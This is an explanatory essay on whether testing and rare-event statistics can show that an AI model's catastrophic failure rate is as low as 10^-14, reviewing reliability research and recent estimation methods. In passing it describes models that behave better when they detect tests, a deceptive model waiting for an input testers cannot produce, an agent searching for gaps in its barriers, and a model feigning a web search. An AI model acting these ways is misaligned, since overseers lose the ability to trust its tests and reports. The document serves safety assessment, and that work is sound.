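Testers can't release a virus to find out whether a model's instructions were good enough to start an epidemic. They can only examine the model's answers, or an agent's actions in a simulated environment, and judge what would have happened next. Counting every dangerous-looking answer as a catastrophic failure would make the test far too strict, because most such answers would never lead to mass death. But testers can't count only the answers that would certainly have done so, because nobody knows things like whether the person asking had a laboratory and the skill to use it. An agent that could tell a simulation from the real world might also behave better in the simulation, in which case a clean record there would be poor evidence about its behaviour elsewhere.

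After each update, the old tests may no longer count. Salako and Zhao (2022) explain in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* that nuclear safety engineers who see a failure during testing typically take the system offline, repair it and start a new series of tests. If an AI developer released a new version every three months, each version would need its own 3 × 10^14 failure-free trials to show a rate of 10^-14, and a year of testing would cost $1.2 trillion.

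Starting the trials again after a repair may not be cautious enough. Salako and Muhammad describe earlier work by Littlewood and Wright, who recommended keeping the failure on the record and assuming that the repair had achieved nothing, because repairs sometimes fail or introduce new faults. In the example with 46 future uses, if the assessor starts by treating every failure rate as equally likely, this raises the total number of trials after one failure from 4,602 to 9,229. The same caution seems appropriate for language models, because retraining one can change its behaviour on questions unrelated to the original problem.

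### Trials that are not independent

The calculations so far assume that the trials are independent. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) examines what happens when an assessor isn't quite sure of that. The two unknowns in its model are the overall failure rate and the chance that a failure is followed by another on the next trial. If the second is higher than the first, failures cluster, and so do successes.

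One study considered assessors who wanted to show a failure rate below 10^-4 and who thought there was a 5% chance that successive results were positively correlated. Under the usual assumption that results are independent, confidence rises towards certainty as trials without failures accumulate. If the assessors allow for the 5% chance of correlation, the lowest confidence consistent with their beliefs rises more slowly, peaks, and then falls towards zero, so further trials without failures eventually weaken the case for the system.

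A clean test result can mean that the system is reliable, that the tests are too easy, or that the grader can't recognise a failure. A system with a failure rate of 10^-5 has less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of passing a million valid tests without a failure, but it is certain to pass if the tests can't detect failures. As the clean run gets longer, a defect in the testing becomes the more likely explanation.

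The effect is easy to reproduce with invented numbers for the AI example. Suppose a developer initially believes that:

- there is a 90% chance that the failure rate is exactly 10^-14 and the tests are valid;
- there is a 9% chance that the rate is a hundred times higher and the tests are valid;
- there is a 1% chance that the rate is too high and the tests can't reveal it.

| Clean lifetimes tested | Chance that the model meets the limit |
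|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 30 | 98.5% |
| 300 | 82% |
| 600 | 18% |

If the first 30 lifetimes of testing produce no failures, they almost rule out the possibility that the model is bad and the tests are valid. After that, a continued absence of failures starts to cast doubt on the tests, because even a model that only just meets the permitted rate should have failed a few times by the end.

In the extreme case, the first test result determines all the others. Salako and Zhao calculate that a system with a failure rate just above 10^-4 would then have a 99.99% chance of passing any number of tests. They stress that their results are the most pessimistic conclusions that fit the assessor's stated beliefs, so real confidence may be higher. But in summarising this work, Salako and Muhammad conclude that even small departures from independence can matter a great deal.

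Confidence rises towards a ceiling instead of falling if the assessor has good reason to think that the system may contain no relevant fault, since a faultless system would also pass every test. In their paper on correlated tests, Salako and Zhao give the example of a reactor protection system that an assessor considers 70% likely to be free of faults. If the assessor also put the chance of positive correlation at 5%, the ceiling would be about 93%, and no number of passed tests could raise confidence above that.

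They did not think the same belief was reasonable for self-driving cars, which rely on machine learning and have already been involved in fatal accidents. They found that, for these cars, a record with a few isolated failures can eventually justify more confidence than a perfect one, because the failures show that the results are not all correlated. But each failure also greatly increases the number of failure-free miles the cars must then drive. A few catastrophes would not be an acceptable way to gain confidence in an AI model, but a tester can plant known dangerous answers among the results and check whether the grader catches them. This would reveal a grader that misses dangerous answers, but not a set of test queries that is too easy.

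## Can statistical methods for rare events close the gap?

Statistical methods for rare events, known as rare-event estimation, can measure much lower failure rates than ordinary testing can, but not rates as low as 10^-14. They either get more information from each test query or infer the rate of very rare failures from more common ones. Researchers have checked them against direct counts down to about one in a billion on toy language models with at most four layers, and about one in 100,000 on commercial models. Any lower estimate rests on an assumption that nobody has tested at that level.

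### Replaying real conversations

The most realistic estimates so far come from OpenAI. In its method, a developer takes recent conversations with an existing model, cuts each one off after a user message, and has the unreleased model write the next answer. An automated grader then counts the failures. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases. OpenAI says it now uses the method in its safety reviews (*Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment*, 2026).

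Replaying real conversations largely solves the problem of unrealistic test queries and makes it harder for a model to detect that it is being tested. Williams and colleagues showed transcripts to a separate copy of GPT-5.2 and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It classed at least 98.9% of conventional test transcripts as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. The rate for replayed conversations was close to the rate for real ones.

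The forecasts were mostly within a factor of two to five of the rates that OpenAI measured after release. The worst error for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their large errors to differences between the test software and the live service, which engineers can fix.

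A failure still has to occur in the simulation to be counted. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of a million. Even if all 1.3 million conversations had involved one model and none had produced a failure, the rule of three would give an upper bound of 2.3 × 10^-6 on the failure rate, 230 million times the limit in the running example.

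### Extrapolating from the worst queries

A test without failures can still show how close the model came to failing. If a model refuses a dangerous request 999,999 times in a million and complies once, that request has an "elicitation probability" of one in a million. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use these probabilities to forecast the failures of a large deployment from a small test:

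1. Measure the elicitation probability p of every query in the test set.
2. Convert each one into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which spreads out the very small values.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the fraction of queries that exceed it.
4. Extend the line to the score that only one query in n would exceed, where n is the number of queries in the deployment.

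Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, gives some reason to expect a straight line. A straight line means that each tenfold increase in the number of queries shrinks the exponent of the worst elicitation probability by the same proportion. Suppose the worst of 100 queries has a probability of 10^-8 and the worst of 1,000 has 10^-6. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, so the worst of 10,000 should have about 10^-4.5 and the worst of 100,000 about 10^-3.4. If the pattern held up to a trillion queries, the worst of them would cause a failure 35% of the time.

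Jones and colleagues tested the method on several of Anthropic's Claude models, using computer-written requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. To save computation, they mostly measured the probability of one fixed harmful answer, which they could calculate from the model's token probabilities without generating text. They used test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and off by a factor of about 50 on average. About a third were too low. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten, was off by a factor of about 250 on average and too low 72% of the time.

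They also forecast the chance that at least one answer in a deployment would be harmful, which corresponds to the lifetime failure probability. With 1,000 test queries and deployments of up to 500,000 queries, the forecasts were off by a factor of 20 on average. A failure budget that relied on such a forecast could put the chance of catastrophe at 1% when it was really 20%.

In these experiments the deployment was at most about 1,000 times larger than the test set. Jones and colleagues suggest that reaching billions of queries would take only "slightly more extrapolation". But going from 1,000 queries to a trillion means extrapolating by a factor of a billion from a line fitted to ten data points. The method also assumes that the worst queries are more extreme versions of the highest-scoring queries in the test set. If one query in ten billion contained a phrase that triggered an unrelated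 flaw, the ten highest scores among 1,000 ordinary queries would not reveal it.

### Sampling from an unsafe copy

Importance sampling makes failures common on purpose and then corrects for having done so. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, create an unsafe version of a model by adding a fixed pattern to its activations, the numbers that pass between the layers of the network. They put the same question to the unsafe version many times and have a grader mark each answer as harmful or not. Each harmful answer then counts in proportion to how likely the real model was to give it:

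estimated failure rate = average of h × (P_real ÷ P_unsafe)

Here h is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for a safe one, and the two Ps are the probabilities that the real and unsafe versions assign to that exact answer.

For example, suppose the real model gives a certain harmful answer once in a million attempts and the unsafe version gives it once in ten. About 100 of 1,000 answers from the unsafe version will be harmful. Each counts as 10^-6 ÷ 0.1 = 10^-5 of a failure, so the estimate is

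100 × 10^-5 ÷ 1,000 = 10^-6

which is correct. Ordinary sampling would need about a million answers to produce a single failure.

The method can go badly wrong if the unsafe version misbehaves in different ways from the real one. Suppose the real model also gives a second harmful answer once in 100,000 attempts, and the unsafe version gives it no more often. The true failure rate is now 1.1 × 10^-5. In 99% of tests with 1,000 answers, the second answer never appears and the estimate stays near 10^-6, about one-eleventh of the true rate. In the remaining 1%, it appears, counts as a whole failure, and raises the estimate to about 10^-3, roughly 90 times the true rate. The estimates average out to the true rate over many tests, but a developer who runs only one test will almost certainly get a figure that is too low.

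Angell and colleagues reduce this danger by blending the unsafe version with the original, or by switching back to the original after the first part of an answer. On five fairly small open models, they could estimate probabilities of around 10^-4 with 500 samples, and needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling. As in Broadwater's tests, repeated attempts exposed failures that did not appear in single answers. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when asked each one once, and to 74% of them at least once when asked each one 10,000 times.

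Angell and colleagues also used those 10,000 attempts to check their estimates. If the true rate is 10^-4, 10,000 attempts produce one harmful answer on average and none 37% of the time. They left requests with no harmful answers out of the comparison. For some requests the method gave much lower estimates, including one of 5 × 10^-12, but 10,000 attempts can't show whether an estimate that low is right.

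Each estimate also covers only one question. To get a failure rate per query, a developer would have to average over the questions people ask, weighted by how often they are asked, and Angell and colleagues leave that for future work. Applying importance sampling to the questions themselves is harder. In experiments on small models, existing methods often found no input that caused the rarest events and returned an estimate of zero.

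### Splitting a rare event into stages

A tester can also approach a rare event through a series of less rare ones. Suppose that one answer in a hundred passes a first danger mark, one in a hundred of those passes a second, and so on through four marks, the last of which is a failure. The failure rate is then

1/100 × 1/100 × 1/100 × 1/100 = 10^-8

To estimate how often samples that pass the first mark also pass the second, the tester keeps the samples that pass the first, copies them, and makes small random changes to the copies, rejecting any change that takes a sample back below the mark. The tester then counts how many of the resulting samples pass the second mark, and repeats the process for each later mark. With 1,000 samples per stage, four stages take 4,000 samples, whereas ordinary sampling would need 100 million to see one failure on average. Seven stages would reach a failure probability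 of 10^-14 with 7,000 samples.

At that size, each stage has about ten successes, so each fraction is uncertain by roughly a third. Random errors partly cancel when the tester multiplies the fractions, but errors in the same direction build up. If all seven fractions are 30% too low, their product is about a twelfth of the true value.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, tested this approach on the lowest probabilities that anyone has checked directly in a language model. The rare event was a harmless one, in which a model given a random string of tokens would have one particular token as its first choice for the next token. Earlier researchers had run 4.3 billion random inputs through three models with one, two and four layers, which gave reference rates for events with probabilities between 10^-5 and 10^-9. An event with a rate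 of 10^-9 had occurred only about four times, so its reference rate has a relative error of 48%.

Parulekar and Liu applied the random changes to the model's activations instead of its text because activations, unlike words, can change by small amounts. Their estimates were centred close to the true values, but the errors for individual tokens were large, sometimes several powers of ten. The method can also produce activations that no real text would cause. They don't know whether the results would carry over to models of modern size, and they describe the method as a diagnostic rather than a way to certify that a model is safe.

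Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, apply stages to complete answers from commercial models. Their method, RARETRAP, needs no access to a model's internals. It turns random numbers into prompts about 40 tokens long and looks for replies that run on for an extreme length. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, the longest tenth of replies exceeded 878 tokens, the longest tenth of the next set exceeded 1,719, and the longest tenth after that exceeded 8,118. In the final set, about a third reached the target of 20,000. The estimate is therefore

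0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335 = 3.35 × 10^-4

and it took 3,700 queries. In the four cases where Eshra and colleagues compared the method with ordinary sampling, the average results agreed. They make no claim about its accuracy at much lower probabilities.

Methods from statistical physics work without fixed stages. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026), Dorman, Gillman and colleagues studied how often a tiny model trained on children's stories writes something very hard to read. Their program cuts a story at a random point, has the model rewrite the rest, and keeps or rejects the new version by a rule that favours difficult text. After millions of rewrites, a reweighting step removes the rule's effect. The program estimated probabilities far lower than 4.2 million ordinary stories could reveal. But when the team doubled the length of the runs, some of the lowest estimates changed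 by nearly 100%, so they trust those only to roughly the nearest power of ten.

All these methods need a score that rises gradually as the model gets closer to the event. Length and reading difficulty are ideal, since a reply must pass 8,000 tokens, for example, before it reaches 20,000. There is no comparable scale from a harmless answer to one that leads to mass death. A grader could rate answers by how dangerous they look, but the worst failure might come from a flaw unrelated to mildly dangerous answers. The tester would then be using the stages to search the wrong part of the model's behaviour.

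### Modelling the network or its scores

The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on the theory of AI safety, hopes to estimate the probability of a catastrophe without finding any input that causes one. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* gives the example of an action that counts as catastrophic only if it is extreme in 20 different respects at once. If researchers could find the internal feature responsible for each, and each feature were active on one input in 100, the combined probability would be

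(1/100)^20 = 10^-40

No amount of sampling could produce such a figure, but it depends on the features being independent. If one input in a million contained something that activated all 20 features together (a common-cause failure), the true rate would be at least 10^-6.

One version of the Center's approach models the first layer's activations as a bell curve, finds the bell curve that best fits the next layer, and repeats this until it reaches the output. The Center considers this framework fundamentally flawed because it does not keep track of how the network computed each value. For example, a network might calculate a complicated yes-or-no answer in one layer, calculate it again in the next, and check whether the two answers match. They always match, but the approximation treats them as two independent coin flips and puts the chance of a match at 50%. When the Center described its programme,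 its methods had not yet outperformed importance sampling.

Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton developed a method that splits each recorded activation into two parts and recombines parts from different inputs. If the parts are independent, a thousand recorded activations give a million samples. Parulekar and Liu found that this method tends to overestimate the probability of the rarest events. It did better than their own method under a scoring rule that penalizes underestimates heavily, but usually worse under a rule that treats both kinds of error alike. Overestimating is the safer error for a failure budget, though a large enough overestimate would rule out every model.

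The Center argues that rough estimates could still expose a model that only pretends to share its developers' goals. Such a model would deliberately cause a catastrophe when it saw an opportunity, so its failure rate should be far higher than that of a model that fails only by accident. Rough estimates could help a developer choose between two models, but they wouldn't show that the safer one met a rate of 10^-14.

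Levy and Perl want developers to prove compliance with a legal limit using RoMA, a method that models a system's outputs instead of its internal workings. The tester makes many small random changes to an input and records the system's confidence in a wrong answer each time. The tester then fits a normal curve to these scores, transforming them first if necessary, and uses the curve to estimate the chance that a score will be high enough to cause an error.

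A normal curve fitted to a set of scores gives a probability for any threshold, even one far beyond the highest score observed. A probability of 10^-14 corresponds to a threshold 7.65 standard deviations above the average, but the highest of a thousand scores would typically be only a little over three standard deviations above it. Small errors in the fit therefore have large effects on the estimated probability. If the true standard deviation is 10% larger than the estimate, the true probability is about 175 times as high. If the scores instead follow a logistic curve, which has a similar shape near the middle but falls more slowly in the tails, the probability is about one in a million. With a hundred scores, a standard statistical test would often fail to distinguish the two curves.

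### What could confirm an estimate of 10^-14?

The table compares the lowest rates at which researchers have some direct evidence that their estimates are accurate. The comparison is rough because some rates are per conversation, some are for repeated answers to one question, and some are for random strings of tokens.

| Method | Lowest rate with a direct check | Evidence | Ratio to 10^-14 |
|---|---|---|---|
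| Replayed conversations (Williams and colleagues) | about 10^-5 | Rates measured after release | 1 billion |
| Extrapolation (Jones and colleagues) | about 10^-5 | 100,000 generated queries per substance | 1 billion |
| Unsafe copy (Angell and colleagues) | about 10^-4 | 10,000 answers per request | 10 billion |
| Stages, small models (Parulekar and Liu) | about 10^-9 | 4.3 billion random inputs | 100,000 |
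| Stages, RARETRAP (Eshra and colleagues) | no lower than 2 × 10^-4 | Ordinary sampling in four cases | over 20 billion |
| Statistical physics (Dorman and colleagues) | about 10^-6 | 4.2 million stories | 100 million |

Observation could refute an estimate of 10^-14 per query but not confirm it. If a model caused a catastrophe within its first billion queries, the estimate would almost certainly be wrong, since the chance of a failure that early under it is only one in 100,000. By the rule of three, a billion safe queries would only put the rate below 3 × 10^-9.

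Developers can check a method at failure rates they can observe and assume that it stays accurate at lower ones. That assumption is reasonable if the rarest failures have the same causes as the more common ones, but nobody can establish this by looking only at the common ones. Agreement between methods would help more if they relied on different assumptions, because two methods that treated the same features as independent could agree and both be wrong.

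A more demanding check would be to plant a fault with a known rate. A developer could train a model to misbehave harmlessly whenever a prompt ended in a particular 14-digit number. If the test prompts ended in random 14-digit numbers, the fault rate would be exactly 10^-14, and the developer could see whether a method recovered that figure without access to the trigger number. Success would be impressive, but natural faults might be harder to find than planted ones. There is also a theoretical limit. The Alignment Research Center points out that a network could be built to fail only when its input solves a difficult logical puzzle. Estimating its failure rate would then require estimating how many solutions the puzzle has, and computer scientists widely believe that no efficient method can do this for every such puzzle.

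Without a check at the right level, doubt about the method can outweigh the estimate itself. Suppose a method gives exactly 10^-14, but there is a 1% chance that it has missed something and the true rate is 10^-9. Over a trillion queries, the expected number of catastrophes is

0.99 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 1,000 ≈ 10

which is a thousand times the budget. The chance of at least one catastrophe is only about 2%. To keep the possibility of a faulty method from adding more than another 0.01 expected catastrophes, the developer would need to be 99.999% sure of the method. None of the published checks comes close to supporting that much confidence.

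### When the inputs change

Estimates for common kinds of misbehaviour can stay fairly accurate when what people ask changes moderately. Williams and colleagues repeated their forecasts with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. The forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for recent ChatGPT traffic, a small loss of accuracy given that the WildChat conversations were two or three years old.

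The chance of a rare failure can be very sensitive to the input. Angell and colleagues had another model reword harmful requests without trying to make them more effective. When one request asked how to make someone feel inferior because of their gender, Microsoft's Phi-4 had an estimated 5 × 10^-12 chance of giving a harmful answer. When the request instead asked for ways to "belittle" the person, the estimate was 1.5 × 10^-3, about 300 million times higher. RARETRAP's estimates changed by up to a factor of a hundred when Eshra and colleagues generated the random prompts from a different model's vocabulary. Eshra and colleagues warn that their figures do not represent failure rates in real use.

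Jones and colleagues assume that test and deployment queries come from the same source, and they acknowledge that attackers may adapt. They propose continuing to measure elicitation probabilities after release to update the forecast as the queries change. A developer can also reweight old results to match a new mix of queries. Neither method covers a kind of query that has never appeared. The Alignment Research Center suggests that a deceptive model could wait to misbehave until it sees an input that its testers can't produce, such as the solution to a cryptographic puzzle that it expects someone to solve later.

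Even when all the queries are familiar, an estimate can be wrong if how often each is asked changes, as in the earlier example of questions about dangerous biology. If an outbreak made questions about one pathogen 10,000 times more common, the expected number of failures on those questions would also rise 10,000-fold, with no change in the model.

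## What besides testing could support so strong a claim?

When a failure rate is too small to measure by testing, engineers argue from how the system is built. They may have reason to believe that it contains no dangerous fault, or that it could cause harm only if several safeguards failed at once. Such arguments have supported strong claims about simple machines, but they are much weaker for a large language model because nobody can explain in enough detail why it behaves safely when it does.

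### Having no fault at all

*Assessing the risk due to software faults* (Bertolino and Strigini, 1998) compares two kinds of evidence about critical software. A statistician estimates how often a program fails, while a "perfectionist" tries to show that it has no faults that could cause those failures. In Bertolino and Strigini's experience, people who build or approve life-critical software think like perfectionists and see an extra check as raising the chance that the program is free of dangerous faults.

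The probability of perfection, P, is the degree of belief that a system contains no fault able to cause the failure in question. The chance of a clean deployment is then

P(no failure in N queries) = P + (1 − P) × P(a faulty model has no failure in N queries)

The last term can't be negative, so the chance of a deployment without failures is at least P, however large N is. A developer who is 99% sure that a model has no fault able to cause a catastrophe can put the lifetime failure probability at 1% or less, whether the model answers a thousand queries or a trillion. The expected number of failures could still be far above 0.01, since a single fault might cause many failures.

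A low failure rate does not give this protection as use grows. The first three rows of the table come from Bertolino and Strigini, and the last applies the same formula to the running example.

| System | Uses over its lifetime | Failure rate per use | Chance of no failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor protection system | 60 | 10^-3 | 94% |
| Flight-critical system on one type of airliner | 3.6 million | 10^-7 | 70% |
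| Critical system in a million cars | 3 billion | 10^-9 | 5% |
| AI model | 1 trillion | 10^-12 | 37% |

For the airliner, a 90% belief in perfection would support a stronger prediction than a proven failure rate of one in ten million flights.

Rushby credits the idea of "possible perfection" to Bev Littlewood and uses it to make sense of aviation's software rules. The rules set 57 objectives for software whose failure would be "major", 65 where it would be "hazardous" and 66 where it would be catastrophic. The corresponding limits on failure are about 10^-5, 10^-7 and 10^-9 per hour. The eight objectives added between "major" and "hazardous" could plausibly raise the chance that software has no faults, but it is hard to see why they should make it fail a hundred times less often.

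### What a clean record adds

Suppose a developer is 90% sure that a model has no relevant fault, and thinks that a flaw, if there is one, would cause one catastrophe per trillion queries on average. By Bayes' rule, the probability of perfection after n clean queries is

0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.1 × e^(−n/10^12))

| Clean queries | Probability of perfection |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 100 billion | 90.9% |
| 1 trillion | 96.1% |
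| 2.4 trillion | 99% |

If the flaw caused a catastrophe every ten billion queries instead, 24 billion clean queries would be enough to reach 99%.

The failure rate of an undiscovered flaw is unknown, so a cautious assessor assumes the worst rate, which is low enough for the flaw to have stayed hidden so far but high enough for it to appear in the next period. Lorenzo Strigini and Andrey Povyakalo worked out how to do this in 2013. On that assumption, a developer who starts out 90% confident that the system has no flaw needs about 3.4 lifetimes without a failure before the chance of another such lifetime reaches 99%, compared with 99 for someone who starts with almost no information.

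Salako and Muhammad show that, as the future period gets longer, the worst-case chance of surviving it falls towards the current probability that the system is perfect, but never below it. They also show that the argument is fragile, because a single failure proves that the system has a fault. An assessor who has stated no other beliefs about the failure rate must then drop the worst-case chance of future safety to zero.

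### Could a neural network be free of faults?

Bertolino and Strigini thought a 90% belief in perfection was plausible if the program was very simple, such as one that compares a sensor reading with a limit and outputs yes or no. They also thought it plausible if the claim covered only a few well-understood kinds of failure, which engineers had ruled out by proof or rigorous checks. Ideally, the assessor would also know how many similar programs from the same company had turned out to be faultless, but in 1998 nobody was collecting those figures.

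A large language model is about as unlike the sensor program as software can be. Training sets its billions of weights, and no programmer can say what each one is for. Similar products also have a poor record, as Angell and colleagues found when they sent the same harmful requests to one of Meta's models thousands of times.

A model that chooses its words at random usually can't be strictly perfect, because it gives every possible next token some probability, however small, unless the developer's settings cut off the unlikely ones. Every harmful answer therefore has some chance of appearing. *On the Probability of Perfection of Software-based Systems* (Zhao, 2016) uses the term "quasi-perfection" for the weaker claim that the failure rate is too small to matter. If a developer were 99.5% sure that the rate was no higher than 5 × 10^-15 per query, the lifetime failure probability over a trillion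 queries would be just under 1% at worst. But testing can't show that the rate is that low, so the developer would need other grounds for believing it.

The best reason to believe such a claim might be that the model can't do the harm. A chess program almost certainly can't help anyone make a virus. A developer could try to give a language model a similar gap by removing virology from its training data. This would also be a reason for confidence, but a weaker one, because the model might work out the missing steps from general biology or from papers a user pasted in.

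Believing that a system is perfect also gives no information about how bad it would be if it were faulty. The first Space Shuttle software had more than a 1% chance of failing to start up correctly, and the guidance system of the first Ariane 5 rocket was certain to destroy it. Bertolino and Strigini point out that a single realistic test would have exposed a fault as bad as Ariane's.

### What a proof covers

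A mathematical proof can justify a high probability of perfection because it covers every input at once. In formal verification, engineers describe in a logical language what a program does and what it must never do. They use software to construct or check a proof that the program, as described, never does what is forbidden. The proof applies to the real system only to the extent that the description is accurate.

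Rushby lists the ways a verified program can still fail. The engineers may have set the wrong requirements, which seems to be the main cause of failure in safety-critical systems. They may also have written the right requirements down incorrectly or incompletely. Researchers ran automated checks on a number of specifications that had never been checked by machine and found flaws in most of them. The proof software may also have a bug. Outsiders worry most about this, but Rushby ranks it last and knew of no case in which a false result was later used elsewhere. The proof checker HOL Light relies on a core of only about 400 lines of code, and a strengthened version of HOL Light has verified that core.

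For a small and thoroughly checked program, Rushby thinks an assessor could put the chance of a wrong formal description at about 10^-4, the chance of a gap in the analysis at about the same, and the chance of faulty proof software at 10^-5 or less. Together these give a probability of imperfection of about 2 × 10^-4. If an assessor could justify the same figure for a language model, its lifetime failure probability would be one-fiftieth of the 1% in the running example.

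The difficulty with a formal proof is stating what to prove. A trained network is a mathematical function, and researchers have proved things about small ones, such as that no slight change to a particular image will alter the label the network gives it. The theorem needed here is that no conversation with the model will decisively help anyone cause mass death. Whether an answer gives that much help depends on the reader's skill, equipment and intentions, and nobody knows how to define that in logic. Better automated provers make proofs easier to produce, but they don't supply the definition. As of December 2026, no developer has published such a proof for a large language model.

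Proof is more useful for the ordinary software around a model. Engineers could prove that an agent has no way to send data except through a monitored channel, or to make a payment without a valid approval code. These proofs would assume that the hardware works as described and that no employee gives the code away. They wouldn't stop a person from reading a dangerous answer and acting on it.

### Isolation, incompatibility and inoperability

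The engineers at Sandia, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, could not show by measurement or proof that a bomb met the one-in-a-million limit in the Walske criteria. They had good reason to doubt the existing safety devices. In January 1961 a bomber broke apart over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two nuclear bombs fell out. On one of them, according to Weaver, the breakup and fall damaged or activated three of the four safety mechanisms, and a single low-voltage switch prevented a detonation. Investigators later found that other bombs had flown with the same kind of switch already enabled, because of shorted wires or human error.

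Around 1968 Sandia's new safety department began to study how components behaved in fires and other accidents. Its engineers displayed the results in a "burned board room" for managers and visiting defence officials. Wires from opposite sides of a warhead could touch, circuit boards could melt and make new connections, and an impact or a stray signal could force a switch closed. These parts were supposed to keep electricity away from the detonators. An analyst working from the wiring diagram would have missed the danger because a fire could change the wiring.

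Within two years the engineers had a new approach based on three principles:

- Isolation: strong barriers surround the parts needed for detonation and keep out electricity and other energy.
- Incompatibility: the switch through the barrier opens only for a complex "unique signal" that an accident is extremely unlikely to produce. The weapon doesn't store the signal, and a wrong one locks the switch permanently.
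- Inoperability: a part needed for detonation fails before the barriers do, for example because it contains a material that melts at a much lower temperature.

The principles let engineers rely on facts that a laboratory can measure, such as the temperature at which a part melts, instead of trying to predict every possible crash and fire, which no one can do. Change was still slow because the military worried that extra safety devices would stop weapons from working when needed. By 1990, only half of the stockpile had the new design.

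An AI agent could have similar protections. For isolation, the developer could keep it off any network that reaches a power grid or a laboratory. For incompatibility, a dangerous action could require a cryptographic key that two people hold and the model never sees, so no text the model reads or writes could replace it. For inoperability, the agent's passwords could expire within seconds if its monitoring system stopped responding.

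The analogy is weakest for a model that only answers questions. Energy must reach a bomb by a particular route, which engineers can block, but a dangerous answer is text that leaves the model by the same route as a harmless one. An attacker can also try thousands of prompts, and a capable agent with the wrong goals might look for gaps in its own barriers, whereas a fire doesn't search for the unique signal. Finally, engineers know why a metal melts but have no comparable theory of what makes a trained network stop refusing.

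### Several safeguards at once

Weaver names independence as a fourth principle, which lets engineers multiply the failure rates of separate safety devices, as they do for aircraft parts. AI developers can also combine safeguards. Suppose a model refuses dangerous requests, a filter screens the prompts and a monitor checks the answers, and each misses one dangerous query in 10,000. If the misses are independent, the chance that all three miss the same query is

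10^-4 × 10^-4 × 10^-4 = 10^-12

Suppose also that one query in a million would lead to a catastrophe without the safeguards. The deployment would then include a million such queries, and the expected number of catastrophes would be 10^-6, far below the budget of 0.01.

Now suppose that one dangerous query in a million defeats all three safeguards, perhaps because it is in an unusual code none of them learned to recognise. Each safeguard still misses one in 10,000, and 99% of its misses are unrelated to this shared weakness. But the chance that all three miss is now about 10^-6, and the expected number of catastrophes is one, a hundred times the budget. To stay within 0.01, the developer would have to keep these shared misses below one in 100 million dangerous queries. Confirming that by the rule of three would take 300 million dangerous test queries, each sent through all three safeguards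 together.

In Knight and Leveson's 1986 experiment, the 27 separately written programs failed on an average of 0.07% of inputs, according to Butler and Finelli. Two independent programs with that failure rate would fail together about once in two million inputs. Shared failures were common enough for Knight and Leveson to reject, with 99% confidence, the hypothesis that the programs failed independently, probably in part because the same inputs are hard for all programmers. AI safeguards may have even more in common, since developers often build the filter and the monitor from language models trained on much the same text as the model they protect.

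Butler and Finelli go further and argue that no experiment can establish independence at the level required. They imagine two programs that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If the failures are independent, both programs should fail together about once in ten billion hours. Suppose they actually do so once in ten million. After a hundred years of testing, engineers would still have a 92% chance of seeing no shared failure, and they might well conclude that the programs were independent, underestimating the risk about a thousandfold. Experiments can reveal a lack of independence when shared failures are common, but they can't establish that such failures are as rare as required.

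Rushby describes one case in which multiplication is legitimate. A complex system does the work, and a much simpler monitor stops it if it becomes unsafe. Engineers multiply the system's failure rate by the probability that the monitor is imperfect. This works because a perfect monitor catches every failure, including those on the hardest inputs. If the system fails once in 10,000 uses and the monitor has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being imperfect, the combined figure is 10^-8. But the monitor has to be simple enough for engineers to be that confident it is perfect. A program that limits how much an agent can spend might be simple enough, but one that recognises dangerous biology in any language would have to be nearly as complex as the model.

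Safeguards that work in different ways are also less likely to share a weakness. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues describe how this helped at the Sizewell B nuclear plant in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*. Experts couldn't agree that the evidence for the reactor's protection software supported its target of one failure in 10,000 demands. Because the plant also had a simpler hardware backup, regulators could accept one in 1,000 for the software, a figure that later tests supported. For an AI model, the closest equivalent to the hardware backup may be outside the AI system, such as the checks a company runs on customers before selling them synthetic DNA.

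### Letting each safe period justify the next

Aircraft makers don't have enough evidence at certification to predict a fleet's safety over its whole lifetime. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) notes that one type of airliner may make 100 million to a billion flights, while test pilots might fly about a thousand before certification. The paper suggests that regulators need only be confident about safety in the first six months, when few aircraft are in service. If those months are safe, they add to the evidence for the next six, when the fleet is larger.

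Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, formalise this reasoning using the example of self-driving cars. They use the worst-case method described above to calculate how much further a system may operate before the risk of an accident exceeds a chosen level. The answer depends on the amount of safe operation so far and on the assessor's initial probability that the system is perfect.

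| Next period, as a multiple of all past use | Initial belief needed for 95% confidence | Initial belief needed for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 7% | 53% |
| 0.2 | 50% | 86% |
| 1 | 82% | 96% |
| 5 | 92% | 98% |
| 100 | 95% | 99% |

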